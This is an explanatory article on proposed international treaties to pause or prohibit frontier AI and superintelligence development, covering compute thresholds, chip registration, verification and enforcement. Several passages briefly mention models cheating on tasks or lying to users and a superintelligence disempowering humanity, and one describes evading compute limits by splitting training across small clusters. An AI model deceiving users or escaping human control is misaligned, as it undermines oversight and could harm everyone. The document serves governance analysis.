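# A precautionary treaty moratorium on large-scale AI development, and the governance it is meant to buy time for

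## What a treaty moratorium on AI is and where the proposals came from

A treaty moratorium on AI would be an agreement among states to suspend the development of more powerful AI systems for a fixed period or until stated conditions hold. No such treaty exists. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Researchers and campaigners have since drafted versions that differ a good deal in what they would stop and for how long. These groups all worry that companies are building systems that nobody can reliably predict or control. Their proposals cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, and often superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

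### What would stop

An AI model gets its abilities from training. A program runs examples or tasks through the model, measures how badly it did, slightly adjusts the numbers inside it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster of specialised chips weeks or months, and most proposals would suspend training runs of this size. Some would also restrict research. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposed an international body that would enforce a ban on large-scale training and limit research. One practical reason to restrict research is that a better algorithm lets a small cluster of chips do what once took a large one, so developers could get around a limit that covered only large runs.

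Nearly everyone defines "large" runs by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP per second is a different measure, of how fast a chip works. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) set his at 10^24 FLOP, a 1 followed by 24 zeros. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 32 years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand such chips working together with no loss of efficiency would take about 28 hours.

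That arithmetic is much of the appeal of a compute threshold. Crossing it in a reasonable time takes thousands of advanced chips, which inspectors can look for. A regulator can also calculate the compute of a planned run before it starts, but can only see the model's abilities afterwards. Compute also roughly tracks ability. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stated that most researchers "currently" regarded training compute as a good proxy for how powerful a system is.

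The word "currently" matters because the compute needed to build a dangerous system changes over time. Miotti conceded this in his treaty, where he described the thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and had the parties meet every year to review them. He expected dangerous systems to need less compute as algorithms improve, and he noted that even new ways of prompting a model can have this effect. A fixed FLOP cap therefore becomes less strict over time unless the parties lower it.

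### Ban, pledge, red line, slowdown

A moratorium is meant to end, unlike a permanent ban. In 2019, for example, 18 scientists asked governments to declare publicly that they would not allow the clinical use of edited sperm, eggs or embryos for around five years (Reints, 2019, *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*). They said explicitly that they did not want a permanent ban. The distinction is less clear for AI because some proposals replace the end date with a condition, which can be so demanding that it is never met. Such a suspension is still a moratorium, but its opponents have some reason to call it a ban.

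A voluntary pause is the developers' own decision, and they can reverse it at will. A joint pause by several labs is harder to arrange than a pause by one. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, therefore called in June 2026 for a mechanism through which leading developers and governments could jointly slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to Quartz (2026).

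A red line forbids a particular use or ability but does not limit the size of training runs. The usual example is a rule against using AI to make biological weapons. A slowdown lets training continue at a lower speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for a slowdown so that risk prevention can keep up with capabilities, and adds that "progress will still seem fast". According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he ranks by difficulty three agreements, all short of a halt, that rival governments might reach. The most feasible is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses. Shared testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on systems that can develop improved versions of themselves would be the hardest.

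States could write any of these into a treaty. The campaign statement in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, for instance, asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Whether to have a treaty is therefore a separate question from whether to stop training, and people who support one often oppose the other.

### What a treaty adds

The case for involving other states starts from the risk that a developer that stops alone will be overtaken. Anthropic has said that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else (quoted second-hand in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries, warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic has a commercial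 interest in not stopping alone, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues more generally that restraint is rational only where each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

A company pledge does not give that confidence, and a national law gives only some of it, within one country's jurisdiction. Under a treaty, each state holds back because the others have bound themselves to do the same. A treaty does not replace national law. Miotti's draft would require each government to ban the forbidden systems at home, for both civilian and military purposes, and the treaty would apply to companies through those national bans.

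Treaties can also provide for verification, which is how parties check that others are complying. Miotti would have states declare the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware and accept checks on it. But he leaves much of the system to be negotiated later, including the protocol for independent investigators and the agency that would enforce the treaty. Turning his outline into a working inspection system would take years of further negotiation.

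A party to Miotti's treaty could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it would have to explain those events in writing and wait six months for the withdrawal to take effect. The delay would give the remaining parties time to react, whereas a lab can abandon a pledge without notice. The withdrawal terms would not address a state that stays in the treaty and cheats.

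Existing international arrangements on AI mostly lack these features. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of these arrangements, found that many rest on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles.

### What the time is for

Supporters of a moratorium value it for three things people could do in the meantime, since stopping development does not by itself make any system safer.

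One purpose of a moratorium is to allow time for safety research. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked AI labs and independent experts to spend the pause developing shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted researchers to stop building larger models and work on making existing ones more accurate, interpretable and robust. Miotti would assign part of this work to the international agency he proposes, which would aim to learn how to control very powerful systems.

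A moratorium is also meant to buy time for rules and the institutions to apply them. The letter calls for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to help tell real content from synthetic, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. Six months later the Future of Life Institute proposed that owners register large accumulations of computing power and that developers prove their systems safe before they get a licence to deploy them. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said at the time that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now".

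The last is a public decision on whether to build machines that might replace or outsmart people. The signatories wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the same objection to Amodei's plan. He agrees that the race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, when Amodei, who is proposing the pace, runs the company that is currently winning.

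These purposes have different timelines. A legislature can set up a regulator in a few years if it wants to, but nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control a superintelligence, or whether anyone can. Public consent may come early or never, regardless of what researchers find. A proposal that names all three purposes still has to specify which one determines when the moratorium ends.

### From the pause letter to the superintelligence statement

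The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to work on large-scale risks from technology, dated its letter 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, the letter said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". It does not mention a treaty.

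Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the Institute listed 27,565. A few early names were false, which the Institute attributed to malicious additions made before it improved its checks.

The letter did not say how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute suggested a compute threshold and stressed that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of products already on the market. On the worry about foreign rivals, it said that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, but it also admitted that the governance work on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". So by the Institute's own account, a pause short enough to keep rivals from catching up was too short for the governance work, and every later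 proposal has had to deal with this conflict in some way.

No leading company paused. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, wrote six months after the letter that companies and consumers had sped up their adoption of AI. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that the labs had if anything accelerated, but pointed to government action within the year. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration on cooperating over AI safety, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. None of these measures suspended AI development, and it is doubtful how much the letter contributed to them, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021.

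Bill Gates, who did not sign the letter, said that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, said that the letter asked for far too little and that the pause should be indefinite. Together, these objections favor a measure that binds every country and lasts longer than six months.

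The first treaty proposals came that autumn. On 31 October 2023, the day before the summit in Britain that produced the Bletchley Declaration, a group of researchers and policy experts called for a treaty with global compute thresholds, a compliance commission and a "CERN for AI safety", named after the physics laboratory that European states run jointly. Content Engine LLC's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) lists the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio among the supporters.

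Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted articles for a treaty, borrowing from those on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. His draft has two thresholds. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Above 10^24, the parties would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems. This ban would also cover models that companies had already trained, which the 2023 letter did not. The agency could lift the cap if there were "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. It would therefore judge its own research, an awkward arrangement that Miotti does not discuss.

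On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a second public appeal, a single sentence that *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes in full. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the first appeal, this one set no six-month period and mentioned no particular model. The early signatories included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security advisor Susan Rice, and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed both appeals, said that this one was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense",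 only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description understates the appeal, because a prohibition that stays in force until someone shows safety is a suspension with a strict condition attached.

A one-sentence statement can attract a wide coalition because it leaves so much open. The signatories did not say who should impose the prohibition, how broad a consensus must be, or whether buy-in means a vote or a survey. There are also two definitions of the superintelligence they want to prohibit. The Institute's announcement defines it as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble, reprinted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, defines it as significantly outperforming all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A system could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one, so a treaty would have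 to choose between them.

The Institute also published a US poll in which 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which seems to count everyone who did not endorse the status quo as an opponent of the race. The 64% figure is a better guide to public opinion, though it comes from a campaign's own poll.

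### Where the positions divide

Many people who disagree about a treaty are now uneasy about the speed of frontier AI. In September 2026, the heads of the four biggest labs backed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz reported. Leaders at the United Nations also called for restraint that month. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls and asked for practical solutions.

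People disagree about how much proof of danger a government needs before it stops a profitable technology, and who has to supply the proof. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on choices made by developers and governments, so how they build AI matters as much as whether they build it. Someone who thinks no present method would keep a superintelligence under control will find little reassurance in this argument, and will want the burden of proof to fall on developers.

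That disagreement extends to how long a moratorium should last. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of 2025 would postpone superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, potentially decades, while Plan A, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), proposes an international deal that spreads its development over perhaps ten years. Inspectors have a harder job under a long moratorium, because the compute needed for a dangerous system keeps falling while they watch the large data centres. A long moratorium also has to produce results, and earlier moratoria on other technologies offer some evidence on whether the time gained leads to working rules or just passes.

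David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded to the labs in September by arguing that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. That is a serious objection to an American pause, but it applies to a treaty only if China would refuse to join, or would join and then keep the inspectors out.

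## Prohibition until safety is shown

Some people who want to stop the development of superintelligence propose a ban with no fixed end date, lasting until there is agreed evidence that someone can build such a system safely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has worked out this position in the most detail. ControlAI, a campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, argues for it in public.

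### Why they want no end date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are not on track to learn how to control a superintelligence before someone builds one. A model's behaviour emerges from the hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, that training adjusts, rather than from code written line by line. The paper argues that developers therefore cannot give a model a particular goal, or say with any certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. It adds that companies have not solved much easier problems. Users can still word a request so that a model produces what its developer tried to block, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts.

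In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues say they do not defend this claim in full, and their treaty does not depend on the strongest version of it. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which a large minority, 38%, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, assuming that someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task.

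They consider even a 10% risk intolerable because one failure may be final. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might permanently disempower humanity, either to stop people from building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Engineers usually learn from failures, but on this view the hardest control problems appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. By contrast, Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted biological weapons, wars and economic upheaval.

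They draw the same contrast with nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it, yet the treaty remains in force. But a superintelligence breakout, in which someone secretly or openly resumes the forbidden work to get ahead, "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

The evidence for this is indirect. Every known case of misbehaviour comes from systems that people could still correct, so these cases cannot show what an uncorrectable system would do. Supporters of a ban reply, in effect, that the only way to settle the matter is to build such a system, which is what they want to prevent.

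Supporters of a prohibition also don't expect to see the danger coming. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and AI that automates AI research might lead to far more capable systems within months or a few years. Companies can also dismantle the warning systems they have. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written with Miotti for ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. Shortly before, the company had announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its systems, the highest rating in its own framework. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The word "another" implies that warnings have already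 gone unheeded. A plan to continue until danger appears would fail whether warnings are ignored or never come.

### From the argument to a treaty

Scher and colleagues reject licensing because, if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, regulators do not know either. The ban has to cover every country if a failure in any one of them would be permanent and affect them all. If warnings are unreliable, the limit also has to be well below the level that anyone now considers dangerous.

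Stopping early would also allow much less intrusive enforcement. Once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm simply by being run, inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. In August 2025 the four MIRI researchers judged that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so they designed a lighter regime focused on training. OpenAI's announcement a year later concerned hacking rather than AI research, but it suggests that a treaty signed now might already need some of the controls they hoped to avoid.

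The agreement has no fixed end date because it is unclear how hard the safety research will be. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short. They therefore want an agreement that could last for decades, which leaders could end sooner if the research went well. Some companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the safety research. The MIRI researchers doubt this would work, because early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

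ControlAI puts more weight on self-interest. The standfirst of *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) reads "No country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity". If governments believed this, they would see nothing to gain from cheating, and the treaty would be easier to keep than most arms control agreements. But a government that trusts its own engineers to control the system would see a gain worth cheating for. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, that some states might be reckless enough to go ahead and that a ban would need strict enforcement.

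### Who would run it

The MIRI agreement of November 2025 has fifteen articles. Each party would commit not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so, and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere. The drafters call the agreement's numbers, including its thresholds, best guesses, though MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives the same thresholds.

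The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first, and perhaps only, members of its Executive Council. The Council would act by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body beneath it would do the daily work, subject to a veto by either country. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

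An earlier version on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spread power much more widely. It gave every party a vote in an annual conference and set up a council of fifteen states, which would take most decisions by majority. Scher and colleagues defend the narrower structure by arguing that fewer states can amend the rules faster, and that these two countries are the ones whose participation matters most. Other countries lose influence, since amendments take effect as soon as the Council agrees. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site also now needs consensus in the Council, so as the text stands either of the two countries could block an inspection on its own soil, whereas a majority could have ordered one under the earlier version. The current draft relies on each side's own intelligence services to compensate for this weakness.

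Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, complicates any treaty with China at its centre. The drafters suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles and admits international inspectors.

### What applies at each scale of training

Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without reporting it. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance and give the Technical Body supervised access to the code and data. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began, and the Technical Body could halt it if the model showed worrying abilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, the parties would prohibit training.

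A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have published the weights, the numbers that make up the model, for many of these. Nobody can recall the published copies, but a treaty can still forbid large modifications to them.

The ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the drafters describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute as the ceiling allows. GPT-4, the limit proposed in the 2023 pause letter, took more than ten times as much. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Under the agreement, people could therefore keep using models that no developer could lawfully train again from scratch. The drafters chose a low number because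 nobody knows what scale is dangerous and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms. They note that arms control has set limits below existing levels before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made its parties scrap dozens of large warships.

### Registering and gathering the chips

Developers could evade these limits by training in secret, so the agreement also covers hardware. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to that of a well-funded university lab.

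Parties would have 120 days to find, list and gather these clusters, and would then update the list at least every 90 days. An owner would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they are, while the owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Factories could keep making AI chips, but officials would track each one from fabrication to installation, and the Executive Council could cap yearly output.

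The limit of 16 is based on how quickly chips could reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations. A company with 1,000 H100s, which would cost around $30 million at the same price, could reach it in just under 12 days. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that speeds up training. Chips spend much of a real training run waiting for data, so the calculation assumes that only half this capacity does useful work. That leaves 10^15 operations a second per chip and 10^18 for the whole cluster, which would therefore reach the ceiling in a million seconds.

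Scher and colleagues repeat the calculation for clusters of other sizes. Alongside each result, they give the time by which they expect authorities to have registered clusters of that size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
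| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the expected date falls at about the time when a hidden cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run. Small clusters are harder to find but also slower, so the plan allows more time for them. Its timetable gives the smallest clusters until the second year, which does not quite fit the treaty's article on chips. That article gives parties 120 days for every covered cluster.

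Someone might try to get round the rule by splitting training across many small groups of chips. Sixty-three unregistered groups of 16 chips have slightly more computing power than the company in the example. If engineers could train one model across them over ordinary connections with no loss of speed, the groups would also reach the ceiling in about 12 days. This would be illegal, because the agreement treats chips that work together over a network as a single cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would be looking for 63 small rooms instead of one warehouse.

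### Limits on research

This is one reason the agreement would restrict research into training across scattered sites. It would also restrict work on better methods for training general-purpose systems, on making AI chips and on designing faster or more efficient ones. The Technical Body would class each activity as controlled (monitored) or prohibited. States would have to stop people from carrying out, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

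Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it as unavoidable, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers get around the limits on computing power. Ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues do not think governments should monitor them even if it were possible.

The drafters' main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen. The precedent is shaky because, as the drafters acknowledge, American courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional. The government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine, *The Progressive*, before the Supreme Court could rule. AI knowledge is also much more widespread than bomb physics was in 1946. The drafters estimate that the leading companies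 employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. They expect to keep track of the people who matter most through measures such as interviews and embedded auditors.

### States that stay out or leave

A country outside the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, because the parties would normally refuse to sell. It could still rent monitored chips in a member country, although the drafters mention cutting off that access too. Members could own chips and run them under supervision, which is meant to encourage countries to join.

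The draft would let a party take "Protective Actions" against anyone who appeared to be building superintelligence, whether or not they had joined the agreement. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on the facilities. Except in an emergency, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the Executive Council would review each action. Scher and colleagues base these actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Their reading is contentious because the article provides for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

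A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its covered chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, and afterwards it would remain exposed to the same actions. These terms are consistent with the belief that one failure could end humanity, because almost any smaller conflict would then seem the lesser risk. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely will see them as giving countries a new reason to bomb one another's data centres.

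### What changed since the 2023 draft

Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty set the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. It defined FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, so a developer training in a smaller format could have argued that the operations did not count. The MIRI draft closes this gap by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher. It also raises the threshold for supervision from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP. A run of that size would take 16 chips a week, so hobbyists would not cross the threshold by accident, and Scher and colleagues considered models of that scale harmless so far.

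The later draft is more lenient on existing models. Nobody could enforce Miotti's ban on models above the ceiling where developers have published the weights, and the MIRI researchers would let people keep running them. They are much stricter on research, which the 2023 draft did not restrict. Miotti planned to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, but the MIRI researchers think this alone would eventually have inspectors searching for ever smaller computers.

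The two drafts also differ in how much power they would put behind the treaty. Miotti left the enforcement agency to later talks and told states to report suspected violations to the Security Council. His treaty would have entered into force once any two states ratified it, so two countries with no AI industry could have brought it into force without stopping any training runs. The MIRI draft would start with the two countries that lead the field and give them an agency, a chip register and the option of force.

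### The objection that the ceiling would catch harmless work

A FLOP count measures the size of a training run but not its purpose. A hospital network training a model to read scans, or a carmaker training one to drive, could pass 10^24 FLOP without getting close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues agree that compute is a stand-in for capabilities, and would rather limit capabilities directly if anyone could predict them.

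The drafters respond by writing exceptions into the text. The Technical Body could authorise safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, including runs above the ceiling if it supervised them. Research on applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling or industrial automation would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. The drafters also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and need narrowing to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers.

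This answers much of the objection for specialised systems, though their developers would have to ask permission. The hospital network, wherever in the world it was, would need an exemption that either Washington or Beijing could veto. If it went ahead without one, it would be presumed under the agreement to be trying to build a superintelligence. The exceptions offer very little for general-purpose models, because the ceiling is meant to prevent better general models, however many patients they might help. The drafters list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among the drawbacks of their plan and judge it smaller than the risk of carrying on.

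## A timed pause with a planned restart

Some researchers who share much of MIRI's worry would rather let development continue under supervision, stop it at a chosen point and restart it later. Choosing that point is difficult. One proposal leaves the choice to government testers, who would stop an individual model when they found it too dangerous. Another would have the United States and China agree years in advance on how capable AI may become before everyone stops.

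### Pausing one model at a time

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty at the end of their review, *International Agreements on AI Safety*. When the treaty entered into force, developers could still train models of any size, but above a compute threshold they would have to submit to audits. The threshold would be set by AI safety institutes, which Britain, the United States, Japan and several other governments have set up to test advanced models. In the proposals they reviewed, regulation begins anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, so leaving the number open postpones a disagreement.

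The audits would take place during training, at intervals the institutes approve, and again at the end. Public examiners would measure what the model can do, try to make it misbehave and inspect its inner workings. The institutes could also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The drafters would like these arguments to show that risk is below a stated number, as in the nuclear industry. The American regulator's goal is that a reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Nobody yet has a comparable way to calculate the chance that a model escapes human control.

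If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that its developer paused work on it. Work on other models would continue, so all development would stop only if the institutes found the same danger in every model. The treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory, unlike several of the proposals its drafters reviewed, which would let a joint institution build models that companies may not.

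The drafters set no length for the pause and no separate procedure for ending it. The treaty requires the institutes to "be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, so presumably the developer could resume once it had convinced them. The same officials would then decide on both the stop and the restart, but it is less clear which country's officials they would be. The review notes that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, because of security clearances, and that the institutes would probably have to accept one another's results. China would then have to trust an American institute's verdict on American models, and vice versa. The drafters say that both countries must join, but when they wrote, China had no official national institute, only five organisations that together did similar work.

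The treaty also depends on tests that its drafters admit are immature. Rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot foresee every way in which a model might do harm. The review cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. For example, answering questions about biology does not show that a model could help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would therefore design tests strong enough to convince politicians and the public that a pause is justified, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. A government would probably want such evidence before halting a company's most valuable product, but gathering it takes time, and training continues in the meantime. Scholefield, Martin and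 Barten expect that people may act only after concrete harm, so they want compulsory reporting of AI incidents to build support for a treaty earlier.

### Plan A, from 2029 to 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a plan that fixes the stopping point in advance. Known as Plan A, it is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good decisions and every other government pursues its own interests. Kokotajlo and his five co-authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. Without a deal, they expect superintelligence in 2030.

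In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and bring in the rest of the world. The deal begins with a general halt to training. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and companies may only run existing models while negotiators work out the rules, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate. In 2035, when the best systems have reached the level of top human experts, the two governments stop raising the ceiling. In 2040 they hand final control of matters such as nuclear weapons to AI systems they have come to trust, while people continue to decide policy. Work on superintelligence also restarts then.

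Plan A has a planned restart date, but the handover also depends on people being very certain that the trusted systems are safe. If researchers missed the date, this condition would presumably take precedence. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that superintelligence follows so soon after the handover "for narrative flow", and that if the systems asked for time until 2100, people should give it to them.

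During the pause, companies would go on building data centres and running expert-level systems by the million or even the billion, so those years would not feel like a pause. Kokotajlo thinks GDP might double every year during the slowdown, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Many readers find that figure far too optimistic, but the case for pausing does not depend on it.

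### What each part of the deal is for

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal is meant to hold even if both look for ways to cheat.

They start with the chips. As under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and only a few factories can make them. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would help locate many of the others. The authors estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Owners would then move their chips to licensed sites, where auditors from the other country would check the monitoring equipment. Alexander says this equipment would take a year or two to develop. With it in place, a government could not train a forbidden model on declared chips without its rival finding out.

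A government might still have hidden the remaining 1.5% of chips. The authors calculate that a secret project with so few chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so fast that their owner gains a decisive lead. By this estimate, the deal provides some security but has a deadline, because a hidden project could eventually succeed. Ordinary phones and computers pose a much smaller risk. Training one frontier model on them would take 5–10% of all those in the world, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and nobody could use that many in secret.

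Plan A would require companies at the frontier to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. It would forbid them to keep dangerous research secret, whereas MIRI would ban its publication. The aim is to let foreign governments and independent scientists spot a risky method before anyone uses it widely, and check whether regulators have judged it well. Publication would also help trailing companies catch up, so that no single firm or country controlled the most powerful systems. Companies would still keep their models' weights private, because a secret project could use published weights and anyone could strip out the models' safeguards.

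The authors also want "multiple companies across multiple countries", as Axios quotes them, to go on developing AI, for the same reason of spreading power. Each company's systems could also watch for suspicious behaviour in its rivals' systems.

The plan includes an unusual safeguard in case the deal collapses. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's forces. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If either side broke the agreement, the other could shut down or destroy the violator's computing capacity, but would expect to lose its own in return. This arrangement, called "mutually assured compute destruction", is meant to keep a collapse from leaving both countries ready to race with far more chips than they had before the deal.

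### Why they would pause late

Plan A expects expert-level AI to do most of the safety research. Once the ceiling stopped rising, companies could use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. Alexander writes of tens of billions of researcher-years, which no human workforce could supply.

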